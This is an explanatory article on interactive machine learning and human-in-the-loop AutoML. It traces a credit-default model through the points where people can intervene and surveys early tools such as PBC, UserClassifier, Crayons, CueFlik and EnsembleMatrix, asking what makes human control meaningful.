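# Interactive machine learning and human-in-the-loop AutoML: what counts as meaningful human control

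## How a model is built and where a person can step in

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Someone still has to decide which examples to use, what kind of rule to look for and when the result is good enough. In interactive machine learning, a person makes these decisions step by step, inspecting the model, changing something and seeing the effect at once. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, leaves many of these decisions to software that searches for a good model and its settings. Human-in-the-loop AutoML keeps the automated search but gives people some influence over it. How much influence they have depends on where in the process they step in, so this section follows one model from start to finish.

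### From loan records to a decision

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype for predicting which of a lender's borrowers will default. Tiwari built it from the records of Lending Club, an American online lender. Its main component is a classifier, a model that assigns each case to a class, here "will default" or "will repay".

Before training, Tiwari had to decide what counted as a default. Loans that Lending Club had written off counted as defaults, fully repaid loans counted as good, and Tiwari dropped the rest. That left 1,345,310 loans, about a fifth of them defaults. These outcomes are the labels, and another lender could reasonably define default differently. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses data from Monedo, a company making small loans in Spain. In that data, a "bad" loan was one with at least three consecutive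 months of delinquency.

A credit model also depends on whose records the lender has, and a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Monedo, unusually, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of the randomly approved loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those it approved in the ordinary way. A model tested only on ordinary approvals therefore looks better than it is. A longer search for better settings will not fix this, because the rejected applicants' outcomes are missing from the data. The Lending Club records have the same gap, since they cover only loans the company issued.

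The next step is to choose the features, the facts about each applicant that the model may use. Tiwari kept 18. The amount of the borrower's last payment had to be dropped because nobody knows it on the day of the application. A model trained with it would score very well in testing but be useless when the lender has to decide.

Features can also create legal problems. In a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate at an applicant's college (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), had led to disparate outcomes for applicants. Earnest agreed to stop using the variable, according to the Attorney General's Office. An automated search that optimizes only predictive accuracy would keep such a variable as long as it improved the score, so a person has to remove it.

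### Training, validation and test

Tiwari divided the loans by year. The 1.12 million loans from 2007 to 2016 were the training data, from which the model learned its rule. The 169,300 loans from 2017 were the validation data, which are used to choose between versions of the model. The 56,311 loans from 2018 were the test data, which Tiwari kept out of both steps to measure how the finished model performs on new loans.

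This separation guards against overfitting. Tiwari used XGBoost, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. Each extra tree fits the training loans a little more closely, but eventually the new trees fit only chance patterns in those loans, and predictions for other loans get worse. So Tiwari tracked the error on the 2017 loans during training and kept the version from iteration 187, where that error was lowest.

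Other settings, such as how deep each tree may grow, need a value before training begins. These are hyperparameters. A person can try a few values by hand, and AutoML can try hundreds. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, write the task as

λ* ∈ arg min over λ in Λ of Ê(λ)

In slightly simplified notation, λ is one combination of settings, Λ is the search space (every combination the search may try), and Ê(λ) is the model's estimated error on validation data. The search tries one combination after another until it has used up its budget of trials or computing time, then keeps the one with the lowest estimated error. Some searches pick the next combination at random. Others use Bayesian optimization, which predicts the error of untried combinations and uses those predictions to choose the next one.

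Ê is only an estimate, so a search that tries enough combinations will find one that looks good by luck. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed a large body of published tuning runs to see how often this does harm. They set aside the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had improved on the starting settings by less than 0.001 on the test score. In about 60% of the rest, the search ended on the best of the settings that had led at some point. In about 10%, its final choice did worse on new data than the default or the first combination tried, and the validation score did not reveal this.

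### What the score leaves out

Tiwari's model was right on 65.4% of the 2018 loans. That is poor by one standard, because a lender that approved every loan would have been right about the 84% that were repaid.

But the two kinds of mistake cost the lender different amounts. The model flagged 5,749 of the 8,867 loans that went on to default, and it wrongly flagged 16,342 loans that borrowers repaid. Compared with approving everyone, using the model saves the lender money if a missed default costs more than about 2.8 times as much as turning away a good borrower. Cristescu and Giordano (2025), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default*, argue that a missed default costs a lender vastly more than a false alarm, so accuracy alone is an inadequate measure of credit risk.

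A search's objective is the score it optimises. If the objective were accuracy, a search over these records would favour models that flag almost no one. The cost ratio isn't in the loan data, so a person has to supply it, either in the objective or later, in the threshold at which a predicted probability triggers a warning (0.23 in Tiwari's system).

Even a well-chosen objective often fails to single out one model. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, gives a small simulated example with 250 loan applicants and ten kinds of model. The software picked a winner by cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts and uses each part in turn as validation data. It then compared the winner with the other nine on 51 held-out applicants and found no statistically significant difference. Two of the nine each classified two more applicants correctly than the winner did.

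A tie of this sort hardly matters to the lender but can matter a great deal to an applicant, because one model may deny a loan that an equally accurate one would approve, as *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this disagreement for each person by training many models of similar accuracy, counting how many predict each outcome, and dividing the smaller count by the total. A result of 0 means that the models all agree, and 0.5 means that they split evenly, so the decision depends on which model the lender happened to pick. When models tie on accuracy, a person can choose between them on other grounds, such as which is easiest to explain, and give up little or no accuracy.

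The last step is deployment, the decision to put the model to use. Tiwari's design leaves each loan decision to a human reviewer, who sees the predicted risk, the features behind it and the relevant lending policy. The reviewer controls individual decisions but doesn't change the model. This kind of control can also go wrong. The ABA Banking Journal reported that Massachusetts authorities alleged Earnest's underwriters often bypassed its models without clear standards or documentation. Someone other than the reviewer usually decides whether the lender should use the model at all.

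### Where a person can intervene

The lending case passes through eight points at which a person could have changed the outcome.

| Point | What a person can decide | What the decision fixes for later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | Which cases to learn from, and what counts as a default | Whose behaviour the model can learn about |
| Features | Which facts about an applicant the model may use | Which patterns it can find |
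| Objective | Which score the search should improve | Which mistakes are cheap and which are dear |
| Search space | Which models and settings the search may try | Which models can win at all |
| Budget | How many trials or hours to allow | How far the search gets, and how many chances it has to be lucky |
| Next candidate | Which settings to test next | Where the remaining budget goes |
| Final model | Which candidate goes forward | How borderline applicants fare |
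| Deployment | Whether to use the model, and for what | Whether any of the above reaches a real applicant |

AutoML mostly takes over choosing the next candidate to try and the final model. Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022), in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, found that automation had concentrated on model development and left the framing of the problem virtually untouched. They describe the aim as making human involvement unnecessary but still possible, though they add that many tools are closed boxes that make it hard to step in. People still choose the search algorithm, search space and budget, as *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes. These choices may determine most of what the search can find, even if nobody intervenes while it runs.

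### Waiting for a person, and listening to one

A human-in-the-loop process stops at certain steps and waits for a person. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an automated research system that has several settings for this. One pauses at three fixed checkpoints, another requires explicit approval at every stage, and a third brings people in at six chosen points, where they help form the hypothesis or review the experiment's design.

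With a human on the loop, the process keeps running while a person watches and may redirect it. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes such a system for improving recommendation models. Its agents are language models that write code, run it, read the results and decide what to try next. After the agents failed in all eight attempts at one kind of tuning, the engineers listed it among the failed directions and pointed the agents elsewhere. When the engineers noticed that the objective rewarded predicting obvious clicks, they corrected it. The search never paused, and each change took effect in the next round.

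These examples suggest that a process which waits for people doesn't necessarily give them more control than one which doesn't. A person who must approve every stage may only be able to accept or reject a model as it is. The engineers never stopped the search, but they changed what it was searching for and therefore which model it produced.

The same distinction applies to older forms of human involvement. In active learning, the algorithm picks the examples it needs labeled and a person labels them. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes this process as dependent on people but controlled by the algorithm. Interactive machine learning also accepts other input, such as corrections to the model's predictions. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes it by its updates, which are immediate, small and limited to one particular aspect of the model. A person can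 therefore see what their input did and adjust their next input. In the traditional process, users gave comments to specialists and waited for a new model that might differ from the old one in several ways at once, which made it hard to tell what any single comment had achieved.

### Two people who click "approve"

Suppose two credit officers each review twenty candidate models in a year, and each approves nineteen. The first officer checks every model's errors on recent loans. She sends one model back because it misses too many large defaults, so the team changes the objective and the search returns a different model. The second officer glances at the headline score and approves. He rejects one model because a form is missing, and the team resubmits the same model the next day with the form attached.

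Both officers have an approval rate of 95%, and a log of their clicks would not show the difference between them. Replacing the first officer with a script that always clicks "approve" would change at least one of the lender's twenty models and remove a check that would have caught other bad models had they turned up. The same script in the second officer's place would change none of the models. The second officer is rubber-stamping, which means approving a system's output without a check that could have led to rejection.

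This is a practical difficulty for anyone who wants meaningful human control, roughly the idea that a system should answer to human reasons and that some person can fairly take responsibility for what it does. A record that a human was present settles very little. Four questions get closer, and they apply to any system, interactive or automated:

1. What could the person change? The eight points above are the places to look, and a system may open one of them and close the other seven.
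2. What did they see? A single score, a list of competing models and a breakdown of who bears the errors support very different judgements.
3. Did their input alter the final model? The comparison to make is with the model that would have come out had they given no input.
4. Could they refuse it? A refusal counts only if the person has the time and authority to make it, and if the same model does not simply come back the next day.

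## 1999–2001: People draw decision trees by hand

By 1999, algorithms had been building decision trees from data for well over a decade. A decision tree is a classifier made of simple questions, and one of the few kinds of model a person can read from top to bottom. In *Visual Classification*, Ankerst, Elsen and colleagues (1999) had a person build the tree instead. Their program, Perception-Based Classification (PBC), displayed the training data as a coloured picture, and the user marked where to split the data. A second version, in 2000, let the user and an algorithm build the tree together.

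### How an algorithm grows a tree

The first question in a lender's decision tree might be whether an applicant's debts exceed 40% of income. If they do, the next might be whether the applicant missed a payment last year. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, where the path ends. The prediction at a leaf is usually the most common class among the training cases that reached it.

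To choose a question, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group of cases is. A common one is the Gini index:

G = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of the group that belongs to class k. A group with only one class has a Gini index of 0, and an even mix of two classes has 0.5. The index is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group, with replacement, belong to different classes.

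The algorithm tries each attribute (or feature) and each place to cut it. For every split, it averages the Gini index of the resulting parts, weighting each part by its share of the cases. It keeps the split with the lowest average, then repeats the process inside each part. This procedure is greedy because it ignores how each split affects later ones. Ankerst and colleagues also objected that most tree algorithms cut a numeric attribute into only two parts at a time and never go back to undo a split.

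In their 2000 paper, *Towards an Effective Cooperation of the User and the Computer for Classification*, Ankerst, Ester and Kriegel illustrated the problem with a small artificial dataset that has two classes and two attributes. When the cases are sorted by attribute 1, the first third are all class A, the next quarter are all class B, and the remaining five-twelfths are all class A. When they are sorted by attribute 2, one half is all class A and the other half is an even mix of A and B. With 1,200 cases, the possible splits compare as follows.

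| Split | Contents of the parts | Weighted Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 A and 300 B together | 0.375 |
| Attribute 1, one cut after 400 cases | 400 A; 300 B with 500 A | 0.313 |
| Attribute 1, one cut after 700 cases | 400 A with 300 B; 500 A | 0.286 |
| Attribute 2, one cut in the middle | 600 A; 300 A with 300 B | 0.250 |
| Attribute 1, two cuts | 400 A; 300 B; 500 A | 0 |

The best single cut on attribute 1 comes after 700 cases. The left part is four-sevenths A and three-sevenths B, so its Gini index is 1 − (4/7)² − (3/7)², or about 0.490. It holds seven-twelfths of the cases, and the right part is pure, so the weighted average is about 0.286. A cut on attribute 2 gives a lower average, so a greedy algorithm starts there. A person who sees three solid blocks of colour on attribute 1 can separate the classes with two cuts.

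The algorithm's tree isn't necessarily less accurate. After cutting attribute 2, it can separate the remaining mixed group of 600 using attribute 1. If the class A cases in that group come from both ends of attribute 1, this takes two more cuts, so the tree has four leaves instead of three. Two ordinary cuts in a row on attribute 1 would also have produced a three-leaf tree, but the algorithm's criterion for choosing cuts didn't favor the first one. In this example, the person's advantage is a smaller tree, which is easier to read and check.

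### Cutting coloured bars

The second version of PBC showed each attribute as a bar. The program sorted the training cases by their value on the attribute and drew each case as one pixel, coloured by its class (Estivill-Castro, Gilmore and Hexel, 2022, *Constructing Explainable Classifiers from the Start*). A useful attribute had long runs of a single colour, while the colours were scattered if the attribute had no connection to the class.

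The user chose a bar and placed one or more cuts where the colour changed. PBC divided the cases at those cuts, and the user picked one of the pieces and looked for the next cut, perhaps on a different attribute. Once a piece was nearly all one colour, the user could make it a leaf and stop splitting it. If a split turned out to be unhelpful two levels further down, the user could go back, remove it and try another. PBC drew each level of the growing tree as bars with cuts in them, just as it drew the data, so the user didn't have to translate between a picture of the data and a diagram of the model.

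Ankerst and colleagues tried the 1999 version on several well-known datasets. Even users who knew nothing about the data beforehand built trees that were about as accurate as those of the leading algorithms and much smaller. The researchers also argued that building a tree gives the user a deeper understanding of the data than receiving a finished one. That is plausible, though understanding is harder to measure than accuracy.

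The compact bars let PBC fit a large dataset on one screen, but Estivill-Castro and colleagues object that this compactness hides the actual values of an attribute and the distances between them. Two neighbouring pixels might stand for incomes one dollar apart or fifty thousand dollars apart. A credit officer may know that a particular income matters, say because a lending rule changes there, but can't locate it on the bar. Each bar also covers a single attribute, so a relationship between two attributes doesn't show up at all. PBC was supposed to bring in expert knowledge, but its display made it much easier for users to spot patterns than to apply what they knew about lending or medicine.

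### Dividing the work

The 2000 version added three functions that the user could call on at any point in the tree:

- **Propose split** found the best cut among the attributes that the user had selected. If the user selected only one attribute, it found the best cut on that attribute.
- **Look-ahead** took a split that the user was considering and showed the subtree that the algorithm would build below it, down to a chosen depth.
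- **Expand subtree** had the algorithm finish the tree from that point on, within limits that the user could set.

In the artificial example, "propose split" would recommend attribute 2, because it uses the same greedy method. "Look-ahead" could correct the mistake by showing that a cut on attribute 1 leads to a tree that separates the classes perfectly one level further down. But the user would have to doubt the recommendation enough to run "look-ahead" on attribute 1.

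Ankerst, Ester and Kriegel used these functions to compare four ways of building a tree on five datasets, measuring accuracy, tree size and time. The algorithm built the whole tree, the person built the whole tree, the algorithm built the top and the person finished it, or the person built the top and the algorithm finished it. Compared with the fully automatic tree, the shared tree was more accurate on four of the five datasets when the person started it, and less accurate on four of the five when the algorithm did. They concluded that cooperation was an efficient way to get trees that were both small and accurate.

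The order of work seems to matter, possibly because the top splits affect every case, so a poor choice there shapes everything underneath. The top splits also involve the most data, so a block of colour there is likely to be a real pattern. Near the bottom, a group may hold only a few dozen cases, and a run of one colour can easily be luck. Working through dozens of these small groups is also tedious, and people get careless. If the machine goes first, the person is left with the small groups instead of the few decisions with the largest consequences.

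The comparison didn't test this explanation, however, and its results are weaker than they look. Ankerst, Ester and Kriegel didn't describe the users, so readers can't tell whether the findings apply to people in general or only to one practised user. They also reported no statistical tests. With only five datasets, a method that had an even chance of winning on each would win on at least four about 19% of the time. The result is a reasonable hint about how to divide the work, and it would have been worth repeating with more people.

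### Drawing around the points

In *Interactive Machine Learning* (2001), Ware, Frank and colleagues at the University of Waikato in New Zealand had users build trees on scatter plots, a more familiar way to display data. Their program, UserClassifier, is part of Weka, a collection of machine-learning software. According to Ware's *userClassifier*, the user picks two attributes, the program plots the training cases against them, and the user draws a polygon around some of the points. Cases inside the polygon go down one branch of the tree, and the rest go down the other. The user can also let another classifier take over at any point in the tree.

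A polygon can express boundaries that a cut on one attribute can't. Suppose borrowers get into trouble when their monthly payment exceeds 30% of their income. On a plot of payment against income, the boundary is a sloping line, and the user can draw along it. A tree that cuts one attribute at a time has to approximate the slope with a staircase of small cuts.

Later software uses the same idea. In Calmcode's *human learn*, a tutorial on a Python library, the reader draws polygons on two plots of penguin measurements, one of bill length against bill depth and the other of flipper length against body mass. The drawings serve as the classifier. The code includes the standard training command for compatibility with other software, but running it does not change the classifier, because the person has already supplied the whole rule.

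Ware and colleagues found that users who drew decision trees by hand often built good classifiers without help from an algorithm, even when they weren't experts in the subject. They did well when a few attributes were enough for a good prediction, but standard algorithms did better when many attributes interacted.

One difficulty is the number of plots. Ten attributes make 45 pairs, and the 18 features in Tiwari's credit model would make 153. A harder problem is that a pattern may not appear in any of them. Suppose a case belongs to class A when exactly one of two yes-or-no attributes is "yes". Each attribute looks useless alone, so a greedy algorithm has no good first cut, but a person who plots the two together sees the four corners in alternating colours and understands at once. With three attributes, a case might belong to class A when an odd number of them are "yes". If all combinations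 are equally common, every corner of every two-attribute plot is then an even mix. The person now has the same trouble as the greedy algorithm, which can at least try many more splits than a person could before tiring.

Ware and colleagues also built an artificial example in which knowledge of the subject let an "expert user" build a much more accurate model than automatic methods could. The example shows that such cases are possible, but because the researchers designed it, it doesn't show how common they are. Their study of real users had only five participants. In the working-paper version, Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000) described a "symbiosis" of user and algorithm as the remaining challenge.

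### Larger studies, and what they measured

Estivill-Castro and colleagues later tested UserClassifier with 50 university students who had spent seven weeks studying machine learning and decision trees. The study confirmed several limitations. Users could see only two attributes at a time. Bars beside the plot were supposed to help them choose which two, but were too small to compare. The program never suggested a split. The tree was in a separate window, so users had to leave the plot to look at it. The tree's nodes, the points where it branches or ends, were plain grey, with no colour to show which still contained a mix of classes.

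These interface faults also affect control. A person drawing a polygon deep in the tree needs to know which cases have reached that point and how the rest of the tree treats the others. UserClassifier users could change any split but could see only part of what the change would do.

For their 2022 study, the same researchers built a system meant to fix these problems. It uses parallel coordinates, a type of chart with one vertical axis for each attribute. Each case is a line, coloured by class, that crosses every axis at the case's value for that attribute. The user splits the data by selecting a range on one axis or a rectangle between two neighbouring axes. The rectangle captures cases that roughly follow a particular relationship between those two attributes. The system puts the most informative attributes first, suggests splits and can complete a subtree, which the user can then inspect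 and edit. The tree stays on screen next to the data.

Unlike PBC's bars, this chart keeps the distances between values, and Estivill-Castro and colleagues give an example where that matters. Two standard measures, one of them based on the Gini index, favour one attribute, but a person would prefer another, where a wide gap separates one class from the others. The Gini index only counts the cases on each side of a cut, so the width of the gap doesn't affect the score. A cut in the middle of a wide gap is probably safer for new cases that fall slightly outside the old range. The researchers conclude that human involvement can produce better models, though one diagram isn't enough to show how often it does.

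They recruited 104 people through the survey platform Prolific, selecting for English speakers with an undergraduate degree who worked in technology or science. None of the study's three parts measured whether people built better classifiers.

In one part, 51 participants saw plain trees and 53 saw trees whose nodes were coloured to show the mix of classes. Both groups estimated each tree's accuracy and picked the leaf most in need of more work. The colours made people significantly faster at both tasks but not more accurate at either. The group with colours was very slightly worse at estimating accuracy, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

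In another part, participants had to decide whether a given case would reach a given leaf. One group followed the tree by hand from a table of values. The other saw the whole path as a parallel-coordinates chart, with the case drawn as a thick black line. The chart group answered 86.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.5% for the other group, and took about a quarter of the time. This is the study's best result, and it is useful to anyone who has to explain a particular decision. But guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, and the chart group still got more than one in eight wrong.

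The last part compared the new system with UserClassifier. Participants watched five pairs of videos, each showing the same task in both programs, and said which program they preferred. Overall, 79.8% preferred the new system, and on individual tasks 66.3% to 79.8% did. I would not put much weight on these numbers.

The researchers compared their own system with an older one, and participants judged both from videos without using either. They were even told in one video that UserClassifier users can't inspect a subtree the algorithm has completed for them.

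In *An Analysis of Machine- and Human-Analytics in Classification*, Tam, Kothari and Chen compared decision trees that people built using parallel coordinates with trees that an algorithm built. The human approach had some advantages in both of their case studies, which they attribute to "soft knowledge" that a person can add while building the tree. Comparing the finished trees is the right comparison, but two case studies can't settle how often that knowledge helps.

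### The user as supervisor

Ankerst, Ester and Kriegel built PBC on the principle that the user is the supervisor and always has the final decision. Developers of many later systems made similar promises. In PBC the user largely did have this control, because they edited the model directly. Each cut they made on a bar became a split in the tree, and no later training step could change or dilute its effect. When a user trains a model with labelled examples instead, an algorithm determines how each label affects the model. The PBC user could also see the result of a cut immediately and undo it.

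The user could also depart from the algorithm's objective. Someone worried about missed defaults could accept a tree with more false alarms without expressing that preference as a formula. Estivill-Castro and colleagues make the same point about their system, in which users can build one tree that catches nearly every case of a chosen class and another that flags only cases that are quite likely to belong to it.

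But a supervisor who accepts every "propose split" will build the same tree the algorithm would have built alone, provided both stop at the same point. "Expand subtree" raises a similar problem, since one click can add dozens of splits. In PBC, the user could look through them and remove the bad ones. In UserClassifier, according to Estivill-Castro and colleagues, the user couldn't see the completed subtree and so had no real basis for rejecting it.

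PBC's supervisor also had limited control. Somebody else had already chosen the cases, the labels and the available attributes, and the supervisor could not change those choices by cutting the bars.

Supervision took time as well. A binary tree with 50 leaves has 49 splits. At a minute per split, drawing one tree takes most of an hour, and the work starts again when the data change. An algorithm can build the same tree in seconds. It can also build the tree ten times on different parts of the data to check that the result holds up. A person can't easily do that, because it would take hours and they would remember the first tree while drawing the second.

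People working entirely by hand roughly matched the algorithms' accuracy in the 1999 tests, but did worse in the Waikato experiments when many attributes interacted. The colours on the screen came from the training data, so a user who kept cutting until every piece was a single colour would overfit, just as an algorithm would. The hand-built trees were small, which suggests that people often stopped well before that point.

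These methods depended on the model being one small tree. Tiwari's credit model combines nearly two hundred trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. A person could move a cut in one tree, but the later trees would then be correcting errors that the earlier ones no longer made.

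## 2003–2014: Users train models by labelling and correcting examples

To draw a decision tree by hand, a person has to express what they know as a cut or a polygon, and often they can't. Few people could write a rule about pixel colours that separates a hand from a wooden desk in a photograph, though anyone can point to the hand. From 2003 onwards, researchers built tools in which the user supplied examples and an algorithm worked out the rule. The user then looked at what the resulting classifier did and corrected it with more examples.

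### Painting a classifier

Crayons was a program for designers of camera-based interfaces, such as a display that responds to a laser pointer. Fails and Olsen, in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003), assumed that these designers knew ordinary visual design tools but nothing about image processing. In the researchers' experience, adjusting an image classifier by hand could take weeks or months. Crayons replaced that work with a loop:

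1. The designer loads some sample images and creates a "crayon" for each class, for example skin and background.
2. The designer paints a few pixels with each crayon and leaves the rest of the image alone.
3. The program trains a decision tree on the painted pixels and uses it to classify every pixel in the image.
4. The result appears as a see-through layer of colour on top of the photograph.
5. The designer paints over the mistakes and trains again. Once one image looks right, the designer moves on to the next.

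In one example, the first tree labelled much of a hand as background. The designer painted over the skin it had missed, and the next tree labelled most of the hand correctly but also labelled some of the background as skin. Another round of painting produced a usable skin classifier.

Dudley and Kristensson (2018) point out in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* that ordinary training on the same labels all at once could produce the same final behaviour. The loop is useful because the designer doesn't know in advance which pixels need a label and finds out by seeing the model's mistakes.

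### Retraining in three seconds

The loop only works if the designer doesn't have to wait, so Fails and Olsen wanted each round of training to take one to three seconds. This was hard in 2003 because designers typically painted around 100,000 pixels, and Crayons computed about 175 features for each one. These features were the colour values of the pixel itself, of neighbouring pixels, and of larger squares around it, up to 27 pixels across.

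Any one task needed only three to fifteen of these features. In conventional machine learning, a specialist would have picked them before training. An interface designer did not know which ones mattered, so the algorithm had to choose. This is one reason Fails and Olsen used decision trees, which select features during training. They rejected neural networks because training took too long. They also rejected nearest-neighbour classification, which compares each new case with the stored examples, because it was slow to run and did not separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

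Even a decision tree took too long to train if the algorithm tried every possible cut, so Crayons tried only cuts in the middle 20% of each feature's values. These cuts split the examples roughly in half, so a tree for 100,000 examples needs only about 17 levels. Fails and Olsen reported comparable results from these shallower trees, though they conceded that the trees were of lower quality. They accepted the loss because designers could correct mistakes quickly, and described their aim as "optimizing designer judgment rather than classifier predictions".

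Five briefly trained users tried Crayons on four tasks that the researchers had solved by programming. Each user painted until the classifier agreed with the researchers' labels on 98% of pixels.

| Task | Fastest (min:sec) | Average | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3:28 | 5:20 | 7:00 |
| Paper cards on a table | 1:25 | 2:30 | 3:35 |
| Robot car on a carpet | 0:27 | 1:02 | 1:28 |
| Laser spot | 0:11 | 0:39 | 1:56 |

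Fails and Olsen put the improvement over hand programming at a factor of a thousand or more. They estimated the programming time instead of measuring it, but the difference between minutes and weeks is so large that a rough estimate is enough to show it.

The 98% agreement is little evidence of how well the classifiers would work on new scenes, because the researchers' labels covered the same images that the users trained on. It is also a weak standard for small objects. In an image of 320 by 240 pixels, 2% is 1,536 pixels. If the laser spot was smaller than that, a classifier that never found it would have passed.

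The users who finished fastest painted a little, trained the model, and looked at the result, while those who painted a lot between rounds or tried to outguess the algorithm took longer.

### Ranking images by example

CueFlik applied the same approach to web image search. Someone who searches for "mountain" and wants scenery may also get a film poster and a picture of a dog. With CueFlik, the user dragged a few scenic pictures into one pile and unwanted pictures into another, and the program used these examples to build a rule for reordering the results. The user could then save the rule and apply it to later searches.

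As Fogarty, Tan and colleagues explain in *CueFlik* (2008), the program scored each image by comparing it with the user's examples:

score = 1 − d₊ / (d₊ + d₋)

Here d₊ is the distance to the nearest image the user accepted, and d₋ is the distance to the nearest one they rejected. An image three times as far from the nearest rejected image as from the nearest accepted one scores 0.75.

"Distance" could mean a difference in colour, edges, texture or overall shape, and CueFlik learned how much weight to give each. It looked for weights that put pictures with the same label close together and pictures with different labels far apart. If the accepted pictures had nothing in common except being mostly yellow, and the rejected ones weren't, hue got most of the weight. The user's examples therefore determined what "similar" meant, but the user saw only the new ranking, not the weights.

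Twelve people tested the program by building rules for concepts such as "product photo" or "portrait", usually from about 1,000 search results. Each person had a sheet of ten target images, which the program did not display. The study measured success by how far each rule moved those ten images up the ranking.

Fogarty and colleagues compared two displays of a rule's effect, one with the entire ranking and one with only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. With the shorter display, people built better rules from fewer examples in less time. The evidence that the rules were better is weak (p ≈ 0.044 with twelve participants), but all three measures favoured the shorter display.

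They attribute this to the full ranking, which draws people into the middle, where the doubtful cases are. People keep adding borderline pictures, and the program starts giving weight to irrelevant details in them. So showing people more of what a model does won't necessarily help them improve it.

Saved rules also carried over to new searches fairly well. People who started from an existing rule gave 17.4 examples on average, compared with 24.2 for those who started from scratch, and took 119 seconds instead of 134. The quality of the rules didn't differ significantly.

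Participants had trouble refining good rules. CueFlik analysed only how pictures looked, but participants didn't clearly distinguish appearance from meaning. One built a rule for "sports action shots", and many such rules worked surprisingly well because pictures with the same meaning often looked alike. But when participants added pictures that fitted the meaning but looked different, the ranking changed in ways they found unpredictable. They expected to add a condition to the existing rule, but CueFlik recalculated all the weights, unlike a hand-drawn tree, where the cuts stayed where the user had put them.

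An undo function can limit the damage from users' mistakes. Amershi and colleagues describe a later version of CueFlik that let users undo steps, remove labels and return to earlier models. In the same amount of time, its users produced better models than people without these functions.

### Who picks the next example

In Crayons the user decides what to label, whereas in active learning the algorithm does. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), the central idea is that an algorithm can reach higher accuracy with fewer labels if it chooses its own training data. This is attractive because labelling takes time.

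One simple method in CueFlik selected the images with the smallest difference between d₊ and d₋, which were closest to the border between accepted and rejected. Labelling one of these images settles a doubtful case, whereas labelling an image that the classifier already handles correctly may change very little.

This method misses mistakes that are far from the border. If a classifier confidently labels a pink wall as skin, for example, the wall is far from the border, so the method won't select it for labelling. A designer looking at the coloured overlay in Crayons will see the mistake immediately and paint over it. But an algorithm can scan ten thousand images, which is too many for a designer to check this way.

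Fogarty and colleagues tested whether these suggested images helped by comparing versions of the interface that showed them in a separate pane, mixed them in with the results, or left them out. They found no significant difference in the quality of the rules, but people took longer with the separate pane than with the mixed display. With twelve participants, the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

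Crayons didn't show users which pixels to paint next or when to stop. Pace addressed both problems in *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a master's thesis at Brigham Young University, comparing seven active-learning techniques in simulations and with users. Three of them, designed for Crayons, performed about as well as the others with far less computation, which matters when retraining must finish within a few seconds. Pace also proposed a display that gives users an overview of where the classifier is "confused".

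Knowing when to stop labelling was difficult. Three traditional methods of estimating accuracy were ineffective in Crayons, while a fourth, based on the same calculation as the new active-learning techniques, did much better. The traditional methods may have failed because people paint mostly where the classifier is wrong, so the painted pixels aren't a fair sample of the image. Neighbouring pixels are also nearly identical, so holding some back for validation hardly tests the classifier on anything new. If that is right, letting users choose the examples means they can't rely on the validation score.

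Letting the algorithm choose the examples also has drawbacks. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people taught a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the examples, but people found its constant questions annoying. Some reported that they stopped thinking or lost track of what they were teaching. They still supplied every label, but they knew less and less about what the robot had learned from them.

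The same study tested two compromises: the robot asked questions only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher said "do you have any questions?" The robot learned as fast with either as it did with constant questioning, and people preferred both to constant questioning, especially the one that let them decide when to take questions. The "propose split" function for hand-drawn trees had also made suggestions only when the user asked. *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) proposed that teacher and learner share responsibility for choosing examples.

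### Combining finished classifiers

EnsembleMatrix had its users work with classifiers that other people had already trained. Its main display was a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a classifier assigns cases of each actual class to each predicted class. For Tiwari's credit model, described earlier, it looks like this:

| | Predicted to repay | Predicted to default |
|---|---|---|
| Actually repaid | 31,102 | 16,342 |
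| Actually defaulted | 3,118 | 5,749 |

*EnsembleMatrix* (Talbot, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used Caltech-101, a collection of images in 101 classes. A classifier's confusion matrix for these classes has 10,201 cells, so the program drew it as a grid of shaded squares and placed classes that the classifier often confused next to each other. A cluster of dark squares away from the diagonal showed a group of classes that the classifier mixed up.

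Users combined eight classifiers, each trained on a different kind of image feature. For every image, each classifier scored each class. Users set a weight for each classifier by moving a pointer or slider, and the program added up the weighted scores and chose the class with the highest total. Users could also divide the classes into two groups and set different weights for each group. After every change, the program redrew the matrix and updated the accuracy.

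If the combined classifier put an image in the wrong group when users divided the classes, no later adjustment could correct the error. The program marked these images on the matrix so that users could see which errors a division would make permanent.

Five participants, ranging from machine-learning researchers to people who had only taken courses, each spent 10 to 30 minutes trying to build the most accurate combination of the eight classifiers. They averaged 87.8% on 1,515 unseen test images, and the best published result was 87.82%. The best single classifiers reached about 65%, and a vote among the eight reached 72%. Three participants beat the published result, but the highest score, 89%, was only about 18 images ahead. One participant divided the classes too finely and overfitted.

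Matching the best published result in half an hour is impressive, but it is less clear how much of that required a person. Talbot and colleagues reached 87.3% accuracy themselves by adjusting only the weights, and they acknowledged that software might be better at finding the most accurate weights. Several participants asked why the researchers didn't automate most of the exploration.

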